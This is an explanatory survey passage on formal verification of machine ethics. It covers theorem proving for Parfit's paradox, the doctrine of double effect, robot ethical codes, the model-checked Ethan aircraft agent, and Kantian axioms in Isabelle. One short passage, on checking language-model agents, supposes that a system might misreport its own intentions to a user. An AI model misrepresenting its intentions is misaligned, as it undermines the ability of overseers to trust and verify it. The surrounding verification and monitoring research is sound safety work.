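The tools are fast enough for this kind of trial and error. Parent and Benzmüller's file on system E and its extensions contains 82 problems, and Isabelle checked all of them in 1 minute 50 seconds on a laptop-class processor with 8 GB of memory. But no program can decide every question in higher-order logic, and some searches run out of time.

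### Parfit's mere addition paradox

Parent and Benzmüller also used their embedding to examine an argument in population ethics, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It compares three populations, here with invented numbers for size and quality of life:

- A has one billion people, each with a quality of life of 100.
- A+ has the same people, plus another billion at 50.
- B has two billion people, all at 80.

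Three judgements seem plausible:

- P0: A is better than B. Otherwise one could repeat the argument with ever larger and worse-off populations, and end up preferring a vast number of lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.
- P1: A+ is at least as good as A, because adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- P2: B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher average and no inequality.

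If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, it seems that B must be better than A. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, respond that "better than" is not *transitive*, so this doesn't follow.

System E ranks worlds, whereas P0 to P2 compare statements such as "population A exists". Parent and Benzmüller therefore define one in terms of the other. A is at least as good as B if A is permitted, given that either A or B exists. A is better than B if, in addition, B is forbidden under the same condition. They then tried different assumptions about the ranking of worlds:

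- *Transitivity*: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- *Totality*: no two worlds are incomparable.
- *Interval order*: a weaker condition than transitivity and totality together. It allows x to seem equal to y, and y to z, while x and z differ noticeably.
- *Quasi-transitivity*: only "strictly better than" has to be transitive.
- *Acyclicity*: there are no circles in which each world is strictly better than the next.

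The table shows whether P0, P1 and P2 are consistent under each assumption.

| Assumption | Optimal | Maximal | Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Transitivity and totality | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| Transitivity | contradiction | contradiction if there are finitely many worlds | contradiction |
| Interval order | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
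| Quasi-transitivity | consistent | contradiction if there are finitely many worlds | consistent |
| Acyclicity | consistent | consistent | consistent |

The software couldn't establish the two entries about finitely many worlds by itself. Sledgehammer proved the contradiction for up to seven worlds but timed out on larger numbers, and Nitpick produces only finite models. Parent and Benzmüller proved by hand that the premises can all be true only if there is an endless series of better and better worlds containing B. They don't recommend avoiding the contradiction this way, because the maximal definition leads to deontic explosion when such series exist.

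They conclude that someone who wants to keep all three judgements can weaken transitivity instead of abandoning it. This is logically correct, but quasi-transitivity is less helpful than it appears from the table. If each population corresponds to a single world, P0 and P2 imply that A is better than B and B is better than A+. By quasi-transitivity, A is then better than A+, which contradicts P1.

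The premises become consistent only because "B exists" can be true in several worlds. Suppose B has a good version and a poor version, and A is better than both versions. A+ is equal in value to A and to the good version of B. The poor version is worse than the good one but incomparable with A+. By the optimal definition, B now counts as better than A+, because the good version of B is at least as good as all the alternatives and A+ isn't. But neither version of B is better than A+, so this is hardly what P2 was supposed to mean.

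Acyclicity can hold even with one world for each population. If A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ and A are equally good, there is no cycle of strict improvements. Anyone who accepts this ranking has to believe that A is no better than A+, even though A is better than B and B is better than A+. Many people would find that about as hard to accept as giving up transitivity.

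## Proving that an action or an agent meets an ethical rule

Deontic logic covers what an agent ought to do, but double effect also depends on what she knows and intends. To prove that an action satisfies double effect, a program therefore needs a logic that includes knowledge and intention. Some researchers have built such a logic and applied it to single actions. Others have tried to prove that an agent will follow an ethical rule in every situation they have modelled.

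### A logic of knowledge and intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, work in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. It builds on the event calculus, which Berreby and colleagues also used, and adds operators that each take an agent and a time:

- K(a, t, φ): agent a knows at time t that φ.
- B(a, t, φ): a believes at time t that φ.
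- I(a, t, φ): a intends at time t that φ.
- O(a, t, σ, φ): in situation σ, a ought at time t to make φ true.

These operators need special treatment. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. The owner is Moe, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary logic allows "the owner of the knife" to be replaced with "Moe", because they are the same person. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, this replacement would imply that the detective knows Moe is the killer, so three true statements would lead to a contradiction.

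The researchers' theorem prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by hiding the contents of such statements. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set out the method:

1. Replace each statement about knowledge, belief or obligation with a single symbol that has no internal structure.
2. Give the result to an ordinary theorem prover, SNARK, and stop if it finds a proof.
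3. Otherwise, go back to the original statements, use the rules for knowledge, belief and obligation to derive new ones, and start again.
4. Give up when the rules produce nothing new.

For example, the premises might be that John believes he is happy and that John believes he is smiling, and the conclusion might be that he believes he is both. In the first round, SNARK receives three unrelated symbols and finds no proof. ShadowProver then reasons from the contents of John's beliefs and adds the combined belief, so the second round succeeds.

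ShadowProver isn't a proof assistant like Isabelle. In 2019, its developers had not yet proved that its algorithm derives only what follows from the premises, or that it finds a proof whenever one exists.

### The conditions for double effect

In this logic, an action satisfies double effect if it meets the following conditions:

- F1: The premises do not imply that the agent ought to refrain from the action.
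- F2: The net benefit, up to a chosen time H, is greater than a threshold γ.
- F3a: The agent intends at least one good effect.
- F3b: The agent does not intend any bad effect.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.

(The printed version of F1 contains an extra "not", which must be a slip.)

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also give a fifth condition: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in the situation, and the action is unavoidable. They didn't formalise it because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning. Without it, their version, like the one by Lindner and colleagues, can permit a harm that the agent could have avoided.

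F1 and F3b hold when something does *not* follow from the premises, so a failed search for a proof counts in the action's favour. If ShadowProver stops searching too early, it may approve an action that the premises forbid.

### Removing people instead of effects

Lindner and colleagues test whether a harm is a means by deleting it from the effects of the agent's actions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord instead remove the people and things involved in the harm. "P3 is dead" names one person, P3, so the program drops every premise that mentions P3 and checks whether the benefit still occurs. If it doesn't, the harm was a means. (The printed formula drops all the other premises instead, another apparent slip.)

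The two tests often disagree:

| Harm | Delete the harm | Remove the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Man's death on the footbridge, one variable for position and death | means | means |
| Man's death on the footbridge, separate variables | side effect | means |
| Child's sore arm after a life-saving vaccination | side effect | means |
| Fat man's death in Foot's cave | depends on the encoding | side effect |

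Removing the victim works better in the footbridge case. Without the man, there is no body on the track to stop the trolley, so it kills the others regardless of how the modeller has represented his death.

The definition gives the wrong result for the vaccination. If the program removes the child, nobody is left to benefit, so it counts her sore arm as a means to saving her life. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention a similar problem with a bat that breaks a window, where the blow and the damage both involve the window. They call their definition "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt.

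The test makes the opposite error in Foot's case of the cave explorers. If the fat man blocking the exit weren't there, the explorers could walk out, so the test classifies blowing him up as a side effect of their escape. It will give the same result whenever the victim is an obstacle that the agent wants out of the way.

For ordinary planners, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a simpler definition, in which a fact is a means to an effect if it is a precondition of one action in the plan and a later action produces the effect. This is much too broad. In the plan "unlock, leave", the door's being locked counts as a means to getting outside, because it is a precondition of unlocking and leaving comes later.

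### Two trolley simulations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their conditions on the switch and footbridge cases, with two people on the main track instead of five. The two, P1 and P2, are at positions 4 and 5. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track, where P3 is at position 3. In the footbridge case, she can push P3 onto the main track at position 3. Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and the threshold γ is 0.5. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* reports these results:

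| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Number of formulas | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | holds | fails |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together took another 0.57 seconds. Pushing fails only on F4, so the program permits using the switch and forbids pushing, which matches the usual survey answers.

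In F2, one death instead of two is a gain of 1, which is above the threshold. But the published formula counts only facts that the action starts or ends, and P1 and P2 are still alive when the agent acts, so it does not count saving them as a gain. The researchers simulated each case with and without the action, and presumably compared the two.

The choice of H also matters. Suppose the trolley moves one position per time step. If it is not diverted, it kills P1 and P2 at times 4 and 5. If it is diverted at time 3, it does not reach P3 until time 6. With H set to 5, the calculation would count the two deaths avoided but not the one caused.

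The agent's intention comes from an obligation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in by hand as a premise, which is that she ought to keep P1 and P2 alive. They would have preferred to derive it from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also explicitly tell human subjects to save the people. A rule turns any obligation that an agent has and believes she has into an intention, provided she knows she is in the relevant situation. This rule idealises the agent, because she always intends to fulfil a duty she recognises.

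No premise gives the agent a duty not to kill P3, whose death appears only as a cost of 1. The encoded case has a single obligation, so it isn't strictly a moral dilemma. If the modeller added an obligation not to divert the trolley towards anyone, the switch would fail F1.

Double effect also forbids some acts that most people admire. For example, a bystander who throws herself in front of the trolley uses her own death as a means. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a version that allows this if the agent knows that the harm is confined to herself. She has to know this about herself, not just about someone who happens to be her. The part of the logic that their published algorithm covers can't express that kind of belief.

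### What an ethical code guarantees

Theorem provers can also test a whole ethical code. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) uses the hospital example of Bringsjord and colleagues, in which one robot could switch off a patient's life support and another could delay a patient's pain medication. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg wrote the four candidate codes in standard deontic logic and translated them into a form that the theorem prover Hyper can handle.

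To find out whether a code guarantees the best outcome, they add the assumption that some acceptable world lacks this outcome, and look for a contradiction. For the code that forbids both misdeeds, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Some acceptable world lacks the best outcome (assumption).
2. Neither robot misbehaves in that world, because the code forbids both misdeeds.
3. If neither robot misbehaves, the outcome is the best one, by the labels the researchers gave the outcomes.
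4. So that world has the best outcome, which contradicts line 1.

Hyper found the contradiction in 2.596 seconds, and another program, Pellet, found it in 2.548. As in the original study, only this code passes the test.

Because the proof covers only acceptable worlds, it establishes that the best outcome *ought* to occur, not that it will.

This test also gives the wrong answer when a code contains a moral dilemma. If a code both requires and forbids the first robot to switch off the life support, the two obligations contradict each other in standard deontic logic before anyone adds an assumption. The program will therefore find a contradiction whatever outcome it tests for, and the code will seem to guarantee both the best outcome and the worst. Furbach and colleagues treat checking a code for consistency as a separate task, and it needs to be done before this test.

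A set of rules may be shown to be consistent by a trivial situation that satisfies them all. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) tests rules for the use of people's financial data in mental health care. The Z3 solver found that the rules were consistent, but its example was a situation in which nobody collected or used any data. The researchers then tried specific situations. Z3 ruled out every violation they described, such as collecting data without valid consent, and allowed data collection when all the requirements were met.

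### Checking every run of a program

A proof that one action meets an ethical rule does not show that the agent's later actions will. *Model checking* instead examines every possible run of a system to see whether a stated property always holds. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) distinguishes between checking a simplified description of the system and checking the actual program, which requires the model checker to work out all the ways the program might run.

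*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to an agent that chooses between plans on ethical grounds. Their earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, described Ethan, a prototype for uncrewed aircraft.

Ethan normally uses plans that its programmers have supplied. The researchers assume that these are ethical and comply with the rules of the air. If none of them applies, or those that do have failed, Ethan gets new plans from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. Ethan compares plans by their worst violations, and breaks ties by the number of violations at that rank and then by the less serious ones.

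The researchers developed three test cases with the help of a former Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot:

| Emergency | Plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks | Ethan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | turn left | runway lights 2, own aircraft 1 | chosen |
| | turn right | person on the ground 3, own aircraft 1 | |
| | go straight on | crewed aircraft 4 | |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on and turning right has failed | turn left | rule to turn right 2 | chosen first |
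| | return to base | collision with aircraft 4 | chosen second |
| | emergency landing | collision with aircraft 4, objects on the ground 3, 500-foot rule 2 | |
| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | land on an empty public road | critical infrastructure 4, 500-foot rule 2 | chosen |
| | land in a field with power lines | critical infrastructure 4, objects on the ground 3, 500-foot rule 2, own aircraft 1 | |
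| | land in a field with people | people 5, 500-foot rule 2 | |

Ethan checks only whether a plan puts a concern at risk, not how likely or how bad the violation would be. If the planner lists a remote chance of hitting someone in a large field, Ethan ranks that plan as worse than one that is certain to bring down a power line.

The model checking covered the case of the approaching aircraft. In the model, this aircraft could appear or disappear at any point, and each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, one for each concern. Together they amount to this:

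*Whenever Ethan selects a plan that violates a concern, every plan it hasn't yet tried violates that concern or one at least as serious.*

Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and involved 54 states. In one example, after turning left fails, Ethan returns to base and risks a collision with an aircraft. The only untried plan, the emergency landing, carries the same risk, so the property holds.

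These four properties don't quite show that Ethan picks the best plan. All four would still have held if it had made the emergency landing instead of returning to base, because both plans violate the most serious concern. The emergency landing is the worse plan, though, because it also violates two other concerns. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

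A slip in the conference paper shows how such checks can be useful. The text on the brake failure ranks hitting a crewed aircraft as the most serious concern and damaging Ethan's own aircraft as the least serious, but the printed code reverses the numbers. An agent that ran this code would continue towards the crewed aircraft, since that plan would violate only a concern of rank 1. The model checker would find the mistake if the properties were based on the ranking in the text, but not if they were based on the ranking in the code.

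The 2016 article claims only that the agent executes the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs", which include the planner's labels. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the plans and labels for each case by hand, so the proof doesn't cover a planner that overlooks a danger. They also had to add extra beliefs to the agent to make its choices checkable. They considered this undesirable because it could affect how the program runs, and they left open whether the method would work for larger problems.

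### Turning a ranking into properties

Proof tools usually check that a property is always true, but an agent with conflicting moral rules can't always follow all of them. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, convert such rules into properties that can always be true. Each rule limits the values that some variable may take in certain circumstances, and a ranking determines which rule comes first. From two rules, their method generates three kinds of property:

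- If the higher-ranked rule applies, the agent follows it.
- If it doesn't apply, the agent follows the lower-ranked rule.
- If both apply and some option satisfies both, the agent chooses such an option.

In one example, an agent controls the traffic light on a priority road. The rule of prudence requires this light to be orange or red while the crossing road's light is green or orange. The rule of urgency requires the agent's light to be green at all times. If prudence ranks first, the agent's light must be orange or red while the crossing road's light is green or orange, and green otherwise. An agent can always satisfy this combined property, although it can't satisfy both original rules.

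In another example, an agent C has to turn down a meeting with A and B and give each of them a reason. C should avoid hurting them and should be honest, and avoiding hurt ranks first. There are four possible reasons, of which the first and third would hurt A and the fourth would hurt B. Bonnet and colleagues work out what C may tell A, and the same formulas determine what C may tell B:

| True reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
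|---|---|---|
| 1. C has a date with A's wife | 2 or 4 | 1 |
| 2. C is ill | 2 | 2 |
| 3. A organises meetings badly | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 4. C had an accident in a car that B lent | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |

The encoding treats a reason as hurtful only to a person who would be hurt by hearing it from C, so when the true reason is the date, C has to lie to A and tell B the truth. This clearly isn't what anyone means by sparing A's feelings, but a prover could confirm that C meets every generated property and would be unable to detect the problem.

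The method also takes no account of how badly an agent breaks the lower-ranked rule. Bonnet and colleagues mention a self-driving car that should stay below 30 km/h on ice, out of prudence, and above 80 km/h on a motorway, out of respect for other drivers. No speed satisfies both rules on an icy motorway. If prudence comes first, any speed from 0 to 30 km/h is acceptable, so the car may stop in the middle of the road.

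The ranking can depend on the circumstances. For instance, respect could come before prudence when the car is taking someone to an emergency department. But the method needs a complete ranking for each set of circumstances, which Bonnet and colleagues take as given. They haven't yet covered rules that link several variables, such as one that allows less ice on sharper bends.

They derive the properties but don't prove that an actual agent has them. They intend to use a theorem prover for this, because complex systems can have too many possible runs for model checking to be practical.

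### Recent systems

The model checker from Dennis and colleagues' work is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it because it checks the agent's actual code before the agent runs, so the checking doesn't slow the agent down.

Ghosh and Smith's prototype, described in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), automatically builds a model of an autonomous system from its obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions. A model checker then checks how the system can behave over time. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes using ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

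Another approach is to enforce the rules while the system runs. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a program that monitors a system's sensor data, works out which ethical rules apply and requests corrective actions. Before use, a separate check looks for rules that never come into effect and for rules that would give the same item two different values at the same time. The second kind of error is often a conflict of obligations, which a person can resolve by ranking the rules.

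Researchers have also begun to apply model checking to agents built on language models. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the checker can treat the language model as an "oracle" that might return any of several answers. The states record information such as the agent's task, its memory and the tools it has used, and the property being checked might be that the agent never exposes personal data. When the outcomes have known probabilities, a related method calculates how likely the system is to reach an unsafe state.

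### Access to goals and intentions

All these guarantees depend on a model of the world. For example, the result for the approaching aircraft doesn't cover a second aircraft, because the model doesn't contain one. To apply double effect, the program also needs information about what the agent intends.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate this with two self-driving cars. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other satisfies the doctrine of double effect. Because the cars act in the same way with the same results, a test of behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

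An agent's values don't reveal what it intends. Most people would highly value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they know how unlikely it is. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require a system to make available for inspection at least what it intends and what it is forbidden to do.

Planners easily meet the first requirement because someone has to give them an explicit goal. Ethan's goals are also written in its program. An agent built on a language model is harder to test for double effect if the checker treats the model as an oracle, because the checker can examine only the model's possible answers. The user could ask the system what it intends, but, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out, she would have to rely on its honesty.

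## Ethical theories as axioms: Kant and Gewirth

The robot that lied to Frank could report that lying is bad but not why, because the modeller had marked it as bad. An ethical theory is supposed to give the reason. Kant thought that a single principle determines whether any act, including lying, is wrong. If a modeller writes that principle as an axiom, a theorem prover can combine it with ordinary facts, such as that people stop believing habitual liars, and derive obligations that nobody listed.

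Lists of obligations also need exceptions. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, points out that a rule against harm forbids a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient until someone adds an exception for surgery. A theory that considers why the surgeon is cutting may not need one. But when a theory serves as the axiom, a mistake in it can affect every verdict.

### Kant's principle in Isabelle

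Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on a maxim that they could also will everyone to act on. A *maxim* is the principle a person takes herself to be acting on, such as "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money".

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone adopts a bad maxim. On the *logical contradiction* reading, the act becomes impossible. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would die out, and nobody could make a false promise. But killing would still be possible if everyone did it, so this reading has trouble explaining why a mother is wrong to kill her crying children to get some sleep. Christine Korsgaard prefers the *practical contradiction* reading, on which a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted the maxim. The mother has to be alive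 to sleep, and if all mothers killed crying children, her own mother might have killed her.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, formalised Korsgaard's reading of the formula in Isabelle/HOL. Singh regards the debate over readings as close to settled among Kantians. However, *An Interpretation and Defense of the Supreme Principle of Morality* (2023), a dissertation that defends the formula, concedes that few philosophers in general believe it succeeds.

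Singh's definitions, in plain notation, are:

```
maxim M             (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G
s wills M           C → A(s)
M is effective      (s wills M) ↔ G
M is not            if everyone wills M,
universalisable     then M is not effective for s
M is well-formed    not (C → G), and not (C → A(s))
```

The axiom is that a maxim is prohibited if it is well-formed and not universalisable. Each condition has to hold in every possible world. Singh added the axiom to Carmo and Jones's deontic logic in about 100 lines of code. Nitpick found a counterexample to the formula in the original logic, so the formula does not already follow from that logic. Nitpick also found a model of the logic with the axiom added, so the two are consistent.

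The definition of "effective" is stricter than the word's ordinary meaning, because the goal has to come about if and only if the agent wills the maxim. Suppose someone eats an apple to stop being hungry, but a sandwich would also have worked. In a world where she eats the sandwich instead, the goal comes about without the maxim, so the maxim is not effective in that world.

Singh discovered while writing the code that the axiom is inconsistent unless it is restricted to well-formed maxims. Her example of a badly formed maxim is "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", where the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. A contradiction arises, for example, from a maxim whose circumstances and goal are both impossible. Everyone trivially wills this maxim, because nobody ever has an occasion to break it. It is also ineffective, so the axiom prohibits it. This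 contradicts Carmo and Jones's logic, in which nothing is obligatory or forbidden in impossible circumstances. Singh argues that badly formed maxims can't guide action anyway, and presents the discovery as an example of software helping philosophers.

### Eight tests and the denial of dilemmas

Singh compared her version with the original logic, which has no Kantian axiom, and with a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. Kroy's central idea is that if an act is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone. The original logic failed all eight of her tests. The other results were:

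| Test | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| The formula is not already provable in the original logic | pass | pass |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | pass | pass |
| Obligations never contradict each other | fail | pass |
| "Ought to do A and B" means the same as "ought to do A, and ought to do B" | fail | pass |
| Acts that not everyone could perform are prohibited | fail | pass |
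| The theory judges maxims, not just acts | fail | pass |
| It can prohibit acts that rely on a convention, such as false promising | fail | pass |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | fail | pass |

Singh checked her code against these tests while writing it, so the eight passes are not independent evidence that the code is right.

The third and fourth tests rule out moral dilemmas. The fourth includes agglomeration, the principle that Bernard Williams rejected, so Anna can't be obliged both to go to lunch and to drive her mother to hospital. Singh proves that any logic that passes the fourth test also passes the third.

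Kant assumed that obligations never really conflict, so these are reasonable tests of whether the code is faithful to him, but they give no reason to think that he was right. A formalisation that allowed for Sophie's choice would fail them, and Williams would consider that a point in its favour. If the axiom in a formalisation that passed them ever prohibited both of Anna's options, she would get a contradiction and have to work out for herself whether it came from a dilemma or a typing error.

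### Lying, joking and the murderer at the door

Singh applies the axiom to two old controversies. The first is whether Kant's ban on lying also covers jokes. Korsgaard answers that a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, whereas a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Singh defines lies and jokes accordingly, and assumes that if everyone uttered a particular falsehood, nobody would believe it. Lying would then defeat its own purpose if everyone did it, but joking would not.

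In the second, a murderer called Bill knocks on your door and asks for Sara, who is hiding inside. Critics say Kant's formula forbids you to lie to him, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the lies and search the house. Korsgaard replies that Bill conceals his plan, so he thinks you don't know he is a murderer. He would therefore believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. If he announced his plan, this reply would fail, and Korsgaard thinks you should then refuse to answer.

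Isabelle accepted proofs that lying is prohibited, that joking is permissible and that lying to Bill is permissible. The printed proofs also list the premises that each one uses:

| Verdict | Premises the proof uses | Premises it leaves idle |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is prohibited | the maxim is well-formed; its circumstances always hold; Kant's axiom | the definition of a lie; nobody believes what everyone falsely says |
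| Joking is permissible | the maxim is well-formed; the definition of a joke | nobody believes what everyone falsely says; the circumstances always hold |
| Lying to Bill is permissible | Bill's own maxim is well-formed; he is at the door | your maxim is well-formed; Bill will believe you; people don't believe what they take to be lies; people notice when everyone acts on a maxim |

The last three premises in the bottom row are Korsgaard's. Singh explains in a code comment that they are idle because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. But the proof's conclusion is that the act is permissible, which is different from failing to prove that it is prohibited. The proof also never uses the assumption that Bill is hiding his plan, so the same steps would permit lying to an honest murderer, a conclusion Korsgaard rejects.

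The proof about lying has a similar problem. It never uses the fact that the maxim is about lying, so the same steps would also prove that throwing a rope to a drowning man is prohibited.

The trouble seems to come from the definition of "well-formed". Singh wants to exclude maxims whose circumstances contain the act, so she requires "C → A(s)" to be false. Like the arrows in Chisholm's paradox, this one is false only where the circumstances hold and the agent doesn't act. The definition requires it to be false in every world, and makes the same requirement for the goal. Taken literally, the definition counts a maxim as well-formed only if its circumstances always hold, its goal never comes about and the agent never acts on it. The counterexample that Nitpick found in the original logic has this form, with a single world in which the circumstances hold, the agent doesn't act and the goal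 fails.

If the agent never acts on the maxim, it is never true that everyone wills it. The conditional "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is then automatically true, so the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim.

This includes the maxim about joking, which another proof shows to be permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the premises about joking contradict each other, and a prover can derive anything from them. The premises about Bill have the same fault, since they include the claim that your own maxim is well-formed. Singh could have found this by using Nitpick to search for a model of each set of premises, but the check she reports covers only the axiom.

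A natural repair is to require only that "C → A(s)" and "C → G" each be false in at least one world. The breakfast maxim would still be badly formed, while ordinary maxims about lying would be well-formed in the sense Singh intended. But the axiom would then cover many more maxims, so someone would have to check its consistency again and find new proofs. The problem doesn't affect Korsgaard's argument, which the existing proofs don't use.

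### Olson's logic of willing and causing

Olson also formalises the practical contradiction reading, but doesn't define effectiveness directly. A maxim has only two parts, an act and a purpose, and the logic has rules about what rational agents will:

- *Consistency*: someone who wills something doesn't will its opposite.
- *Closure*: someone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
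- *Life*: someone who wills anything is alive.
- *Maxims*: someone who acts on a maxim performs the act and wills the purpose, and the act causes the purpose.
- *Causing*: if an act causes a result and the agent performs the act, the result comes about.

The closure rule conflicts with the doctrine of double effect. Under the rule, if a bystander wills that she pulls the lever, and it follows that the man on the side track dies, then she also wills his death. Defenders of double effect say that she only foresees it.

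To test a maxim, Olson assumes that the agent wills to act on it and also wills that everybody does. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. The example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay a loan. The "everybody" version can't require the whole world to make false promises to Jan, so a substitution rule replaces the names. The agent, and anyone else named in the purpose, becomes "everyone". People named only in the act become "someone". The result is "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". The proof then runs as follows:

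1. Someone else also wants travel money, so if everyone follows the maxim, someone makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. So nobody believes them.
3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. So Karli's promise won't get her any.
4. Karli wills that everyone follows the maxim. By closure, she wills that her promise doesn't get her the money.
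5. She also wills to act on the maxim herself, so she wills that her promise does get her the money.
6. By consistency, she can't will both.

The second line makes the proof too easy because it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises. Karli's own promise to Jan is therefore enough to produce the contradiction, even if nobody else adopts her maxim. The proof doesn't need universalization, the step that is supposed to make the test Kantian. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add words such as "most" and "few" to the logic.

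The second case does depend on everyone adopting the maxim. Karli considers murdering Jan, a rival candidate, to get a job and keep it. If everyone did this, someone who wanted the job more than they wanted Karli alive would murder her, and she wouldn't keep the job.

In the third case, Karli decides never to help anyone, so that she has more leisure. Everybody wants leisure, so if everyone adopted her maxim, nobody would help her. But nobody can stay alive without any help from others, and Karli must be alive to will anything.

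Kantians distinguish these cases. In the first two, the act stops serving its purpose, so there is a strict duty never to do it. In the third, the maxim conflicts with something every agent must will, so there is a looser duty to help some people sometimes. Olson's logic, unlike Singh's, separates the two kinds of contradiction.

The resulting duty to help is odd, though. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible, so the theorem is that Karli ought to help someone *in order to have leisure time*. Kant would hardly have called that a moral motive, and the logic was designed to take motives into account.

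Olson wrote the proofs by hand, and the paper reports no machine check. A proof assistant would have caught at least one slip, in the murder proof, where Olson infers that Karli's act causes her purpose but cites the rule that she performs the act and wills the purpose.

### Tailoring a maxim to pass

Suppose John Doe's maxim is to lie for easy money if he is named John Doe. If everyone adopted it, only people named John Doe would lie, and trust would survive. The maxim passes Kant's test, although it is clearly no better than ordinary lying. This *tailoring objection* applies to any version of the test that lets agents choose how to describe their actions.

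Singh includes circumstances in the maxim, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, and accepts that this leaves her system open to the objection. A Kantian can reply that a person's name is morally irrelevant, but then someone has to say which circumstances are relevant. Singh leaves this to future work.

Sometimes there are good reasons to describe a maxim better. Critics of Kant say that a man's maxim of marrying another man to share his life fails the test, because there would be no more children if all men did this. Kantians reply that the real maxim is "when I love a man, I will marry him". Korsgaard's solution to the murderer case also depends on describing the lie as a lie to a liar. A defender needs some way to tell these better descriptions from John Doe's trick.

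Olson leaves circumstances out because of this objection. The substitution rule also removes names, so Karli can't make an exception for people called Karli. But she can put the detail into her purpose instead. Suppose she murders Jan to get the job, keep it and become the youngest director in the firm's history. If nobody else has exactly that purpose, nobody murders Karli when everyone adopts her maxim, so no contradiction follows and the murder is permissible. Olson answers that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her aims. But the proof requires the stronger premise that somebody does share them.

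She could also redescribe the act. Olson gives the example of calling the murder "destroying a collection of cells", and concedes that choosing the right description may still take moral judgement. Leaving out circumstances therefore makes tailoring harder without preventing it. It also means that a modeller who wants to distinguish lying to Bill from lying to an honest caller has to build the difference into the act or the purpose.

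In another Isabelle project, *Einführung in mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, Diekmann (2023) tries to restrict maxims directly. The file *Theory SchleierNichtwissen* defines well-formed maxims by adapting John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for society without knowing what position they will hold in it. A maxim that favours John Doe should fail, since someone behind the veil doesn't know whether she is John Doe. Diekmann admits to departing from Kant by judging actions only by their outcomes.

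### Gewirth's argument

Kant's formula has to be applied to a maxim. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth wanted to derive obligations from less, the mere fact that someone acts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he first set out the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld*, his leading defender, Beyleveld, identifies Gewirth's principle with Kant's categorical imperative.

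The argument takes the point of view of an agent thinking about her own actions. In Beyleveld's numbering, the main steps are:

- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose, so I am an agent.
- (2) My purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
- (4) My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods, at least for me.
- (5) I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
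- (13) Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

The last step is that if I have the right simply because I am an agent with purposes, then every other agent has it too. Gewirth called this result the Principle of Generic Consistency because he thought that an agent who rejects it contradicts herself, even if she has accepted no moral premise.

### The premises Isabelle needed

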